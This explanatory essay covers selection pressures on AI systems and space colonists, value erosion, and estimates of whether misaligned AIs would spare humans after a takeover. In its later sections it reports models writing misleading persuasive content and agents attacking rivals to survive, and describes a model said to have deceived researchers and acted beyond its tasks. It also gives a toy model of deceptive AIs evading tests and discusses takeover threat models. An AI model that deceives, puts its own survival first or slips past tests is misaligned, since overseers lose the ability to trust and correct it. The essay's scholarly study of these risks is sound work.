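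Careful agents may also lose time by stopping to think. Most of this thinking can wait, since they can claim territory first and decide later what to do with it. They would still have to settle some things before launch, such as whether to colonize at all and how to keep their colonies from turning into locusts. If this took 100 years and they had no rivals, the delay would put only about one part in 50 million of the reachable universe out of range. But a rival that left the same solar system at once, at the same speed, would arrive everywhere a century earlier and could claim everything, unless bad luck slowed it down.

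Moral constraints are harder to defer than goals about how the world should end up, because they govern an agent's conduct from the start. An agent that lies during the race and plans to be honest afterward is not following a rule against lying. Following the rule might still make up for the disadvantage it creates if others preferred to trade with agents they could trust. Carlsmith notes that liberal societies have done well in the past century, but he thinks a hundred years is too short to show that no harsher system could outcompete them.

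A commenter on the talk similarly distinguished goals unrelated to how an agent survives from values that are part of its way of life. A utilitarian can postpone building a happy world, but a traditional culture that abandoned its customs for a billion years would hardly be the same culture when it resumed them.

Buhler argues in a follow-up to his thesis that concern about suffering is an especially serious handicap in a race to colonize space. He compares two groups that want happiness, only one of which also wants to avoid suffering. If careless expansion creates some suffering along with the happiness, only that group has reason to slow down and take precautions. It can't put them off until the race ends, because any suffering in the machines that do the colonizing, or in a war with other colonists, will already have happened. People who worry most about suffering also tend to doubt that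 colonizing space is a good idea, so many of them might not take part.

The handicap matters only if the group acts on its concern. A group that wants to minimize total suffering would have a strong reason to compete if careful expansion would cause little suffering and careless rivals would cause much more. The groups most likely to fall behind are those that refuse to cause suffering themselves, even to prevent others from causing more. Buhler says he is deeply uncertain how much the effect matters.

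Carlsmith also mentions agents that don't care what their successors want, and so don't need to use resources to prevent drift. This advantage would be small for probes that only follow stored instructions, but it might matter for probes that have to make their own decisions.

### Whether locusts would appear

A listener objected that bad agents may also be handicapped by rules they won't break or things they can't bear to destroy. Carlsmith admitted that his argument is a little unfair because he gets to choose the opponent. It would be astonishing if no possible rival had an advantage over good values. But good values will face only the rivals that actually arise, which might not include locusts.

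People could then allow a wide range of values and forbid only the creation of locusts. But locusts could arise without anyone creating them on purpose. An agent that begins to value money, territory or growth for their own sake may gain a slight advantage over one that values them as means. Selection could therefore move a population toward locusts in small steps, and it might be hard to say when the law should intervene.

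Selection might also not favor any one type of agent in the long run. Carlsmith points out that a shark beats a gorilla in the water but loses to it on land. If one type of agent beats a second, the second beats a third, and the third beats the first, then none is the most competitive in general, and the population could keep changing without ever settling on locusts.

### Whether locusts could take what others hold

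A commenter on Carlsmith's talk thought there was about an 80 percent chance that defense has the advantage in space. The commenter reasoned that attackers have to use a lot of resources to cross great distances, so whoever reaches resources first can protect them with a small part of what they hold. On that view, doing nothing about locusts would lose about 20 percent of the future's value on average.

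This estimate seems to assume that locusts would take everything if attack were easier and nothing if defense were easier. But even perfect defenses protect only what their owners have already claimed. If locusts launched a tenth of the first probes and kept pace with everyone else, they would get about a tenth of the territory without attacking anyone. That would raise the average loss from 20 percent to 28 percent.

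The most detailed case for defense is a 2026 video by the career advice organization 80,000 Hours, based on an analysis by Millidge. It describes a war between two neighboring galaxies, each fully controlled by one civilization, and covers three weapons. If the attackers could combine the light of enough stars into one laser, they could blow Earth apart in a few thousandths of a second, and nobody there would see it coming. But if the galaxies are 2.5 million light-years apart, the attackers see each target where it was 2.5 million years ago, and their light takes another 2.5 million years to arrive. They could hit stars and planets, which move predictably, but not habitats that keep changing course at random.

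Missiles can steer, but they are slower than light. If they travel at 90 percent of light speed, defenders who see the launch have more than 250,000 years to prepare, and they only need to push each missile slightly off course. An invasion fleet would have to slow down before it arrived, which would make it visible for thousands of years, and it would then fight far from its supplies. The video concludes that an attack would use more resources than it could gain, so even a paperclip maximizer would get more paperclips by staying at home.

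That conclusion is less reassuring about locusts. 80,000 Hours makes an exception for attackers that value destruction for its own sake, because heavy losses may not deter them. They would still have to get past the defenses.

Defenders also have much less warning inside a galaxy, where selection within a civilization would take place. A missile traveling between stars five light-years apart at 90 percent of the speed of light would arrive less than seven months after the light from its launch. If the most productive structures are too large to dodge a missile, their owners must also choose between wealth and safety. The video recommends taking stars apart and spreading their fuel among billions of moving habitats, which would use energy somewhat less efficiently than structures built around the stars.

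Viewers of the video also objected that attackers might hide their launches by using light sails instead of rockets, or overwhelm the defenders with numbers if they had a billion-year head start. One viewer recalled that early designers thought of airplanes as boats in the sky and were surprised by how unstable they were. Some military theorists argue that attackers have the advantage in space because defenders there have nowhere to hide and no fortified ground. Given these doubts, the 80 percent figure is at best a reasonable guess.

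No amount of territory would protect anyone from vacuum decay. Empty space may not be in its state of lowest energy. If it isn't, a bubble of lower-energy space could in theory form and spread at nearly the speed of light, destroying everything it reached. The commenter who favored defense estimated about a 40 percent chance that someone could cause this deliberately. The essay *Destroying the universe* gives about a 90 percent chance that our vacuum is unstable, but says that even a civilization that controls a galaxy probably couldn't trigger the decay. If triggering it were possible, a reckless minority could make the kind of threat that Christiano described.

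### What a locust world might contain

Carlsmith thinks a locust world may be less bleak than the usual picture of identical machines that copy themselves and feel nothing, because locusts would need to build spaceships, outwit rivals and keep learning. If any mind that can model itself and the world is conscious, a locust world would be full of conscious beings. It might also be as varied as an ecosystem, with new strategies constantly replacing old ones.

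Other good things seem less likely to survive. Locusts might cooperate with useful partners, but they would have no reason to be kind to the weak, and they would still fight wars. Carlsmith compares such a world to nature today, which some people admire and others find horrifying because of the suffering. If he is right about consciousness, a locust world could be much worse than an empty one.

A listener suggested that competition might instead reward goodness, as markets reward companies that give people what they want. Carlsmith answered that markets serve those who can pay. Two unconscious AIs, one that wants staples and one that wants paperclips, could trade and both get more of what they want without anyone being better off.

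### What could keep competition from deciding the future

Carlsmith concludes that the best futures probably require some limits on competition, at least to prevent locusts. People might ban creating them, or restrict space colonization, population growth and military power. Like Bostrom, he worries that whoever enforced the limits might become a tyrant, and he compares such control to Cronus eating his children so that they could not overthrow him. When a listener said these limits sounded like what liberal democracies have done with capitalism, Carlsmith agreed that his proposal was not very different.

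Assadi calls it an "evolutionary future" when competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. Such a future need not be bad. Three conditions could prevent it (a world government, strong coordination or a strong advantage for defense), but each would have to last. Even a world government that lasted a million years would cover only a small part of the time that Earth can support life.

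Coordination can work without a government. In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, protected their fishing grounds by limiting licenses and dividing the water into numbered spots. They drew lots for the spots, moved to the next one each day, and enforced the rules themselves. But they could see who was in the wrong spot, while colonists many light-years apart would learn of a violation only years later.

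A defensive advantage can also disappear. Farmers replaced hunter-gatherers on the continents, but those on the Andaman Islands in the Indian Ocean kept their way of life, perhaps because farmers could not reach them. That protection ended when ships improved.

If all three conditions are necessary protections in the sense that competition wins when none of them holds, the chance of an evolutionary future is at least

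P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination) × P(no strong defensive advantage)

where each probability assumes that the earlier conditions have failed. Assadi does not supply numbers. Someone who gave each failure an even chance would have to accept at least a 12.5 percent chance of an evolutionary future, provided that humanity did not die out or lose control to AI first. To get this below 1 percent, they would need to be nearly 80 percent confident in each condition, even after the others had failed.

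A high probability of an evolutionary future would not by itself justify devoting much effort to preventing it. Assadi points out that such efforts are less likely to succeed if competition shapes history more than deliberate choices do.

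## Selection among AI systems and the firms that build them, 2021 to 2026

AI systems already compete for users, and the firms that build them compete for customers and investors, so researchers can check some of the erosion argument's premises against real cases. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that this competition will probably favor AIs that spread at people's expense, even if some developers build altruistic ones.

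### How the conditions for selection apply to AI

Hendrycks argues that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection. The systems differ from one another because companies, armies and individuals adapt them to different purposes. New systems resemble old ones because developers modify earlier versions or reuse the same data and methods. Some spread faster because users adopt the ones that work well and rival developers imitate them. After Google's Chrome browser drew users away from Internet Explorer, for example, Microsoft later built a browser on the same underlying technology as Chrome.

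These conditions are easy to meet. Hendrycks says that car designs and musical genres also evolve in this sense, but he thinks AI agents are more worrying because they can act on their own, compete with people and eventually carry on without them. He considers it certain that selection will act on AIs, and treats its strength as the open question. He expects it to be strong if there are many varied AIs, they change quickly, and firms or countries compete intensely.

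### Why selfish traits might spread

Hendrycks calls an AI selfish if it tends to spread itself at others' expense, whether or not it intends to. Suppose one company tells its AI never to break the law, while another tells its AI only to avoid getting caught. The second AI can also break the law when that is profitable and unlikely to be detected. If it judges those occasions well, its owner earns more and other companies copy it. Similarly, if switching off an AI would cut a hospital off from its records, that AI will probably outlast one the hospital could easily replace.

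Cooperation also evolves and could make AIs kind to one another, but Hendrycks doubts that it would extend to people. Animals help those who can return the favor, and humans may have little to offer far more capable AIs. Animals also help their relatives, and AIs are much more similar to one another than to humans.

Hendrycks expects an extreme form of value erosion in the long run. AIs that can edit their own goals would come to value their own spread above everything else, because those that valued anything else more would lose. However, a patient AI could keep other goals by putting off acting on them.

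Hendrycks's broad definition of selfishness makes his conclusion easier to reach. An AI that puts people out of work counts as selfish even if it is only doing what its owner asked, and so does a chatbot whose charm makes people reluctant to delete it. Markets plainly favor some traits like these. The more frightening claim, that selection will produce AIs that want to survive and dominate, needs a separate argument. In Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023), the economist Tyler Cowen objected that Hendrycks's case was purely verbal and asked for a formal model like those in biology and economics.

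### Who decides which systems spread

The most detailed reply is *The Selfish Machine?*, by the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich. They accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. Dog breeding meets them too, yet many breeds are gentle and obedient, because people kill dogs that attack them or stop those dogs from breeding. Boudry and Friederich call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. By this standard AI is domesticated, since developers decide which systems to release, modify or abandon, and they have reason to abandon deceitful ones.

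Domesticated AI can still be dangerous. Some breeders want vicious dogs, and an army might select the most lethal weapons. Hendrycks anticipated the objection that human choice would resist competitive pressure. He answered that developers under pressure will choose whatever keeps them competitive, so their choices pass the pressure on to the AIs. The outcome then depends largely on what the people choosing AIs can see and what they care about. Customers will drop an AI that cheats them, but they have less reason to drop one that cheats strangers on their behalf.

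Boudry and Friederich point out that AI development also differs from natural evolution because engineers make large, planned changes and firms borrow ideas from one another, which mixes lineages. Planning gives people more control over the result, but borrowing is less reassuring because harmful traits can also pass between lineages, as antibiotic resistance does among bacteria.

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich say AIs would "go feral" if they began to copy themselves without supervision. They agree with Hendrycks that competition among such AIs for money and computing power could gravely endanger human societies. Copying alone would not create this danger, because selection also needs new variants, and most computer viruses, for example, spread without mutating. AIs that controlled their own reproduction might also plan their evolution, as breeders do, and the effect on people would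 then depend on the criteria the AIs used.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, two biologists and an AI researcher, have since drawn the same distinction in *Evolvable AI* (2026). They contrast "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, with "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. They think AI capable of evolving in this way may emerge soon from current trends. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), Boudry disagrees about how soon this could happen. The evidence in *Evolvable AI* comes from biology and decades of experiments with digital organisms. It shows what evolution can do once it starts, but doesn't establish whether developers will allow that.

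### What imperfect control would favor

People might also keep control of how AIs reproduce but exercise it badly. According to TechRadar's *Experts warn that evolving AI is like an invasive species*, any imperfect attempt at control will select for traits that help AIs escape it.

Suppose, as a simple model, that people use a million honest AI systems, whose number stays constant, and 1,000 deceptive ones. The deceptive systems look more useful, so users make 5 percent more copies of them in each generation. Tests then remove 30 percent of the deceptive systems, but there is one they cannot detect.

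After 20 generations, the 999 detectable systems have fallen to about 2, while the undetectable one has become about 3. The developers would probably conclude that their tests work, since only about 5 deceptive systems remain out of 1,000. But more than half of those are now undetectable, and if nothing changed, the undetectable systems would outnumber the honest ones after about 283 generations.

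The model assumes that an undetectable deceiver already exists. Boudry and Friederich object to this assumption, because an AI has no reason to hide selfish aims unless it already has them. For natural selection to produce such an AI gradually, each generation would have to be slightly more selfish than the last without provoking an effective response from its designers. Boudry and Friederich know of no compelling reason to expect this. Developers would also have many generations to improve their tests, but they might not do so, because the tests would seem to be working.

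### Firms that use up what people need

Competition might also harm people without making any AI selfish. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch tells several stories in which humanity dies out although no single person or machine causes it. A robust agent-agnostic process is one whose outcome depends little on which agents carry out which parts. Critch gives wars and economies as examples. Replacing one general or one manager may change little if the next one faces the same pressures.

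In the story of the "production web", firms first use AI to help their managers and later to replace them. The most automated firms make deals faster and win business from the rest. Automated firms in mining, construction, electricity and manufacturing trade more and more with one another, until they can operate without any outside companies. Their shareholders grow richer at first, but nobody fully understands what the firms are doing. The firms gradually use up things that people need and machines do not, such as farmland and drinking water. By the time people agree that the firms must be stopped, they depend on them too heavily to do it.

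A participant in the online discussion asked where a firm that really served its shareholders would go wrong. Such a firm could automate as fully and produce as efficiently as its rivals, and its shareholders do not want to die of thirst. This applies the reasoning of strategy-stealing to companies.

Firms that each serve their own shareholders can leave all shareholders worse off, as they can with pollution. Suppose 1,000 firms, each with its own shareholders, can each save $1 million by dumping waste that does $5 million of damage, spread evenly across all the firms' shareholders. A firm's own shareholders bear only $5,000 of the damage it causes, so a firm that serves them faithfully will dump the waste. If every firm does so, each group of shareholders gains $1 million and loses $5 million.

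Everyone in this example still cares about clean water, and every shareholder would vote for a ban. Carlsmith expects better technology to help people end races like this one by agreement. The production web is therefore a danger mainly if people fail to agree in time, or if some owners prefer profits to a livable planet.

### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the worry from firms to whole societies. It argues that economies, governments and cultures have served people fairly well partly because they have depended on people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. If AIs filled these roles better and more cheaply, institutions would have less reason to respond to what people want. Dafoe had made a similar point about workers and citizens.

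A firm or country that kept people in these roles would pay more for the same results and lose ground to competitors. Leaders might therefore keep replacing people even if they saw where this was leading. This could happen without any AI disobeying anyone, so testing each system for deception would not prevent it.

The argument's appeal to competition is more convincing about work than about power. A firm with slow human managers might go bankrupt, but a country need not fall behind because its citizens vote or own shares in automated firms. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that such rights would last once governments no longer depended on their citizens. That may be true, but it is a point about bargaining power that would apply even to a singleton with no rivals.

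### Training language models to win over an audience

Batu El and James Zou of Stanford tested what happens when developers select only for success with an audience. In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), whose title alludes to Alexander's essay, they trained two small language models, Qwen and Llama, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated people with different personalities chose the one they preferred. The researchers then trained the model on the winning versions and, in a second method, also trained it to predict the simulated people's comments.

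El and Zou compared the trained models with the originals on material that neither had been trained on. Another AI checked the messages for false or harmful content. The table gives results for the second method, with the rise in win rate measured from 50 percent.

| Task and model | Rise in win rate, percentage points | Misleading messages before training | Misleading messages after training |
|---|---|---|---|
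| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9 percent | 1.3 percent |
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 | 2.3 percent | 2.6 percent |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7 percent | 7.2 percent |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 | 5.1 percent | 6.4 percent |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7 percent | 4.8 percent |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 | 7.8 percent | 5.5 percent |

Both models also used more populist rhetoric in the election messages and encouraged unsafe behavior more in the posts. The models did this despite instructions to stay truthful. One trained model advertised a watch case as silicone when the product description did not mention the material. Another raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80.

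The models' competitive success was less closely linked to misalignment than El and Zou suggest when they say it came at the cost of alignment. Llama's social media posts won more often while becoming more truthful, and Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading but hardly won more often. Llama's sales pitches won 5.9 points more often, but only 0.3 percent more of them were misleading, so the extra falsehoods can explain very little of the gain. In a test with real people, participants preferred the trained Llama's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons. This confirms that it wrote more persuasively, but doesn't show that lying was the reason.

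The experiment most resembles careless breeding, in that the researchers chose what to reward and left out honesty, which usually declined a little. A company could reward honesty too, but it would have to pay to check for it. The experiment measured what the models wrote, so it doesn't show whether their goals changed. Because the researchers compared the trained models with untrained ones, the training process itself may also have caused some of the decline, whatever the audience preferred.

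### Language models short of food

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, placed language models in a simulated world where they had to find energy to stay alive. The agents could move, share energy, reproduce, or kill others and take their energy. The instructions explained these rules but did not tell the agents to survive. When energy was plentiful, agents running on GPT-4o-mini reproduced without being asked, and their numbers grew exponentially.

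In a harsher test, the researchers put two agents next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no food. Staying still used one unit per step, so an agent that killed the other could roughly double its remaining time. GPT-4o attacked in 83 percent of trials and two Gemini models in 50 percent. The other five models never attacked, and one of them, Claude 3.5 Haiku, shared its energy in 83 percent of trials. These percentages could come from only six trials per model, with 83 percent being five out of six.

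Adding one sentence that told the agents they were players in a simulation game cut GPT-4o's attack rate from 83 percent to 17 percent. Masumori and Ikegami take this as a sign that the original attacks reflected a genuine survival instinct. It could equally mean that the model was responding to the kind of story the prompt suggested. If a value guided the model's behavior across situations, one sentence should not change that behavior so much.

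The researchers also told agents to fetch treasure. All but one model always complied when the route was safe. When the route crossed lethal poison, compliance fell to 33 percent for four models, while three others still complied every time. Masumori and Ikegami conclude that some models put survival before their task. But the agents that obeyed got only about half as far as on the safe route, so they may have died before reaching the treasure. An agent that stayed out of the poison might have judged the task impossible rather than put survival first.

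Nothing in these tests selected for aggression. The researchers did not train the models, and the agents in the fast-growing population all ran on the same model, so no inherited difference could spread. Masumori and Ikegami suggest that the models picked up survival-oriented habits from human writing. If so, the habits come from our own evolutionary history, and AIs could have them before competition had selected for anything. Some models also attacked where others shared, and selection could act on that difference if such agents competed over many generations.

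### Two decisions by AI companies in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Critics cited this decision in a November statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company", as The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*.

A firm that pauses alone falls behind its rivals, and the world gains little safety if they continue. If the erosion argument is right, we should therefore expect firms to drop promises to pause. A firm that does so may be suppressing the value behind the promise rather than losing it, but outsiders will find it hard to tell which, especially when the firm also profits from the change.

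OpenAI decided the other way in September, when it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model had failed to follow instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized by Gangwar (2026) in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. OpenAI had expected it to be much better than its predecessor at working without human help.

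This is domestication as Boudry and Friederich describe it. A developer found deceit in a capable system and refused to let the system spread, despite strong competition. But customers don't want an assistant that uses their apps without permission, so OpenAI may also have had commercial reasons. The decision is weaker evidence about harms to people who are not customers, or about deceit that tests miss.

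Neither decision shows selection, which would require evidence that cautious firms grow more slowly than reckless ones over many such choices. OpenAI's caution seems to have delayed it only a little. It had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, and it released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, as Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #195*. If every new generation of models needed such a delay, however, the company would lose time with each one.

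## What it would cost AIs to spare humans, estimates of 2023 to 2026

OpenAI could hold back a deceptive model because people still decide which AI systems spread. If AIs took that power, human survival would depend on how much they had to give up to keep people alive and whether they had any reason to do it. Since 2023, several researchers have tried to estimate both. Most expect the sacrifice to be tiny for AIs as a whole, but they disagree sharply about whether AIs would make it.

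### Why an indifferent AI would kill everyone

In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, considers an AI that doesn't care about humans or any other conscious life and could achieve its goals better with more resources. He assumes this indifference in the post without arguing for it.

Such an AI could burn living things for energy or enclose the Sun in solar collectors, which would freeze Earth. Although space holds far more energy than Earth does, the AI would take Earth's energy too, as long as it was worth more than the effort of collecting it. People might also build a second superintelligent AI that could become a serious rival, and Soares thinks killing people would be easier than watching them forever. Human labor wouldn't protect people either, because an AI that could rearrange matter well enough could turn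 a human body into a better worker. The number of horses fell sharply after the car arrived, and the remaining ones survive because some people like having them around.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the same institute, calculates in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024) that an AI would give up about 4.5 parts in 10 billion of the Sun's output by leaving a gap in its collectors to light Earth. The same fraction of the billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is $77, and Arnault doesn't give $77 to everyone who would like it. Great wealth doesn't give its owner a reason to make even a small gift. Keeping human bodies alive would take much less energy than lighting the planet. At 100 watts each, 8 billion people use 800 gigawatts, about five millionths of the sunlight that reaches Earth.

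Soares acknowledged in the discussion below the post that this doesn't show AI will probably kill us, since an AI might care about people. If it cared only a little, the outcome would depend on how much it had to give up to spare them.

### A delay of about a month

In a comment on Soares's post, Christiano guessed that killing people would gain an AI between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion of its resources. Most of this gain is time saved. An industry that grew as fast as possible would wreck the climate and kill many people as a by-product, and keeping Earth livable would slow it down by "more like a month than a year". Burning the biosphere would add very little, since by Soares's rough figure, quoted from memory, it holds about as much energy as ten days of sunlight on the same area.

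Delays this short put little of the universe out of reach because it is so large and old. In the earlier example of careful colonists without rivals, a delay of 100 years put about one part in 50 million of the reachable universe out of range. At that rate, a one-year delay loses one part in 5 billion, and a one-month delay about one part in 60 billion. Christiano's range then corresponds to delays of two days to five years.

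Christiano argued that when sparing humans would take so few resources, even a very weak preference for or against human survival would matter more than those resources. One trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year. People would spend far more than that on protecting the environment, helping aliens, or respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist.

Guarding against people would also take few of a powerful AI's resources. Christiano thought that even a moderately advanced civilization could keep the chance of serious trouble from humans below one in a billion using much less than a trillionth of its resources. Another commenter added that several superintelligent guards for every person would not require much compared with keeping the person alive. This answers Soares's point about a second superintelligence, but only once the AI is firmly in control.

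### When a few days matter

Christiano still thought an AI takeover would have about an even chance of killing billions of people, most likely through conflict between AIs. Growing a few days faster brings AIs as a group almost nothing in the long run, but it could give one of them a much larger share of the total. An AI at war might therefore ruin the human habitat or seize what people need, even if it would have spared them in peacetime.

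Christiano considered two other causes more likely than indifference. Relatively weak AIs might kill people to carry out a threat, or because they had no other way to be sure that people wouldn't fight back. AIs might also have wishes that conflict with human life, such as wanting to turn Earth into a giant data center, being unwilling to wait before colonizing space, or disliking people.

Soares replied that a single AI would probably gain a decisive lead so fast that fights over resources would be short. If so, Christiano's top-ranked danger mostly disappears, and human survival depends on the winner's values. Soares thought it moderately likely that the winner would care slightly about something like humans, but expected it to build an improved imitation of humanity, which Soares counted as killing us.

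In 2023, Christiano separately estimated a 22 percent chance of an AI takeover and an 11 percent chance that most people would die because of one. He warned readers to treat the numbers as having half a significant figure.

### Greenblatt's estimate of the cost

Ryan Greenblatt's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (Redwood Research, 2025) gives the most detailed estimate. It assumes that misaligned AIs already hold practically all power. Greenblatt counts altering people beyond recognition without their informed consent as death, but not uploading people who would agree to it. Extinction here means that everyone dies within 300 years as a result of the takeover.

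Greenblatt expects that keeping people alive would delay industrial expansion by probably less than a month, and very likely less than a year. This would reduce the resources the AIs could eventually reach by well under a billionth. If they kept people only as uploads, the reduction might be about a trillionth.

The delay can be short, Greenblatt explained, because AIs could expand at full speed until they had enough industry to build shelters, pause while they moved people in, and then carry on, even if that meant boiling the oceans. Leaving Earth in good condition would require a longer delay, probably less than a year and at most about three years.

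After that, AIs could give people a whole star and lose almost nothing more. If the reachable universe contains, in round numbers, a billion galaxies with 100 billion stars each, AIs would lose about 1.7 billion stars from a month's delay, so giving up one more would hardly matter. Most of the loss therefore comes from the one-time delay, and continuing to support people would take negligible resources. But these figures measure what AIs lose together, which may be very different from what one AI loses to its rivals.

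### Three cases where slight care is not enough

Greenblatt lists three cases in which an AI's slight care for people would not save them from industrial expansion. In one, the AI is so impatient that waiting a month would lose it much more than one part in a million of what it values. Avoiding this takes extraordinary patience by human standards. Ana, the patient saver in the earlier example, discounted the future by 1 percent a year, so she would lose about one part in 1,200 by postponing everything for a month. To lose only one part in a million, an AI would have to discount the future by no more than about 0.001 percent a year. If selection favors patience, as Christiano expected, AIs would give up less by delaying expansion to spare people. Greenblatt adds that impatient AIs would have less reason to attempt a takeover and more reason to accept a deal with humans.

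In another case, several AIs are in a massive industrial race and cannot coordinate. An AI that cared only slightly about people would not keep them alive if doing so would lose it a substantial fraction of its resources. Christiano thought this exception was the most important, but Greenblatt doesn't estimate its probability separately.

Finally, an AI might care slightly about humans but never act on it. Human organizations are rarely good at pursuing tiny priorities unrelated to their main work, because even a project that needs few resources takes attention. Greenblatt considers this plausible but unlikely for AIs, which might be better at handling small tasks during a huge industrial expansion.

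### How the figures combine

Greenblatt gives an 85 percent chance that AIs would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive, either because of their own preferences or because others would reward them. If they do, he gives about a 20 percent chance that a slight motive would not be enough. The chance that AIs have such a motive and that it is enough is therefore about 70 percent (0.85 × 0.8).

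Greenblatt also sees a 30 percent chance that AIs would care much more about humans, enough to spend over a thousandth of their resources on them. Care that strong would probably outweigh impatience or the pressure of a race, so it lowers the 20 percent to about 15. The chance of survival rises a little more because some AIs may not want to expand quickly. That leaves about a 25 percent chance that industrial expansion kills a large fraction of humanity, including a 15 percent chance that it kills everyone. AIs could also kill people during the takeover, or because they wanted people dead or altered.

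| Cause of death | Chance of extinction | Other deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15 percent | Another 10 percent chance that a large fraction of people die |
| AIs that want people dead or altered | 4 percent | Another 4 percent chance of many deaths |
| The takeover itself | 5 percent, if industry does not kill everyone | About 25 percent of people die on average, counting extinction |

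If the three causes were independent, the chance of extinction would be about 22 percent. Greenblatt puts it at roughly 25 percent. In the remaining 75 percent of cases, about 35 percent of people die on average, which adds 26 percentage points and brings expected deaths to about 50 percent of everyone alive. This is an average over very different outcomes, so half of humanity isn't necessarily the most likely number to die.

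All of these inputs are guesses by one author, Greenblatt, who calls the notes low-effort and the topic very speculative. Greenblatt has also changed the numbers before. In the discussion of Soares's post, Greenblatt first gave a 50 percent chance that AIs would kill more than 99 percent of people after a takeover, then about a third, and later 20 percent.

The result depends heavily on how often AIs that care slightly about people fail to spare them. Before the last small adjustment, AIs with no motive to spare people contribute 15 percentage points to the risk from industry, and AIs whose motive isn't enough contribute about 13. If a race were certain and only strong care could withstand it, the risk from industry would rise to about 70 percent.

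### Why AIs might care, or be paid to

A reader who accepted the outline of Greenblatt's argument put the chance that AIs would care even slightly about humans at no more than 10 to 15 percent. If 12 percent replaced Greenblatt's estimate of 85 percent and nothing else changed, the chance that such care kept people alive through the industrial expansion would fall from about 72 percent to about 10 percent. The result depends far more on this estimate than on whether sparing humans would delay the AIs by a week or a year.

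Christiano's main evidence that AIs might care slightly about humans is that humans care slightly about weaker creatures. In a 2023 exchange with Soares, he estimated that people would devote more than a millionth of their resources to protecting such creatures' preferences, although evolution wasn't directed at making people kind. Developers train AIs to imitate people and to appear kind to them, which might make the AIs actually kind to some degree. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* similarly suggests that AIs trained on human writing might want humanity to survive, much as people wouldn't want an existing civilization of intelligent octopuses to die out.

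Christiano thought that selection would hardly act against such small amounts of kindness, because they use so few resources. But he agreed that an AI would eventually stop being kind if its training kept putting it in situations where kindness was a serious liability. Long competition between AIs could have the same effect if sparing people was a greater disadvantage to each AI than to AIs as a whole.

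Greenblatt gave somewhat more weight to the possibility that others would reward AIs for sparing people. For example, the AIs might meet aliens who cared about human survival. Matolcsi (2024) made a stranger proposal in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*. If humanity builds AIs that share its values, it could later run realistic simulations of AI takeovers and give 10 real planets to every simulated AI that left people alone. An AI that had just seized power wouldn't know whether it was in one of these simulations. If sparing Earth meant giving up one planet in reality, the AI would gain on average by doing so whenever it thought the chance of being in a simulation was more than 1 in 11.

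The offer of 10 planets is probably too small, because it leaves out the delay. In the round numbers above, an AI would lose about 1.7 billion stars by waiting a month, so 10 planets would not persuade one that wanted as many stars as possible. A civilization that owned most of the reachable universe could offer much more. Soares raises a different objection, that humanity's failure may already be so close to certain that hardly any successful version of it would exist to run the simulations. Matolcsi answers that the odds of success looked better 200 years ago, and that civilizations that diverged from ours then could also make the offer.

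### Whether slight care buys anything

An AI could prefer a world with people in it and still never devote any resources to them. A critic of Greenblatt's notes imagined a shopper who values peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents. The shopper buys only peaches, rather than spending 1 percent of the budget on apples. Likewise, an AI that had to give up one galaxy out of a billion to spare Earth might compare Earth with that galaxy's 100 billion stars and choose the stars. Owning the other galaxies would change its choice only if each additional galaxy was worth less to it, or if it valued variety.

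Greenblatt replied that slight care, as the notes use the term, means willingness to spend a billionth or a trillionth of one's resources, however much that amounts to. Greenblatt thought even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain another galaxy, but agreed that an AI that cared only about how matter ended up would have no reason to favor the people using some of it. The small share of resources needed to spare people therefore helps them only if the AI objects to killing them, and a mild preference for a universe with humans in it might not be enough.

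The same critic suggested that an AI might also want to make Earth beautiful, fill it with intelligent life or rid it of cancer, in ways that killed everyone. Greenblatt answered that AIs could first move people somewhere else, using few resources. Moving people would not protect them from an AI that wanted to change the people themselves, rather than just use the planet.

Yudkowsky and Soares consider such changes likely. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that an AI's other preferences would distort any small preference about humans. People who love nature might still remove the parasites that eat animals alive, and an AI that liked humans might likewise edit them.

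Even an AI that used a billionth of the universe to give free people what they want could do so disastrously. It might grant every wish until somebody wished for humanity's destruction, or hold people to the values of the 2020s forever. If it counted all animals as people, it might build a paradise for nematodes. Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as illustrations of the many ways an AI could care slightly, not as predictions. The examples show that survival doesn't guarantee a good life, but several of them would leave people alive, and Greenblatt was estimating only survival.

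In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, Yudkowsky and Soares call it "overwhelmingly more likely that AI kills everyone", though they give no percentage. They say their book's title isn't meant to express complete certainty, and compare it to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend about to drink poison, even though a brilliant doctor might save the friend.
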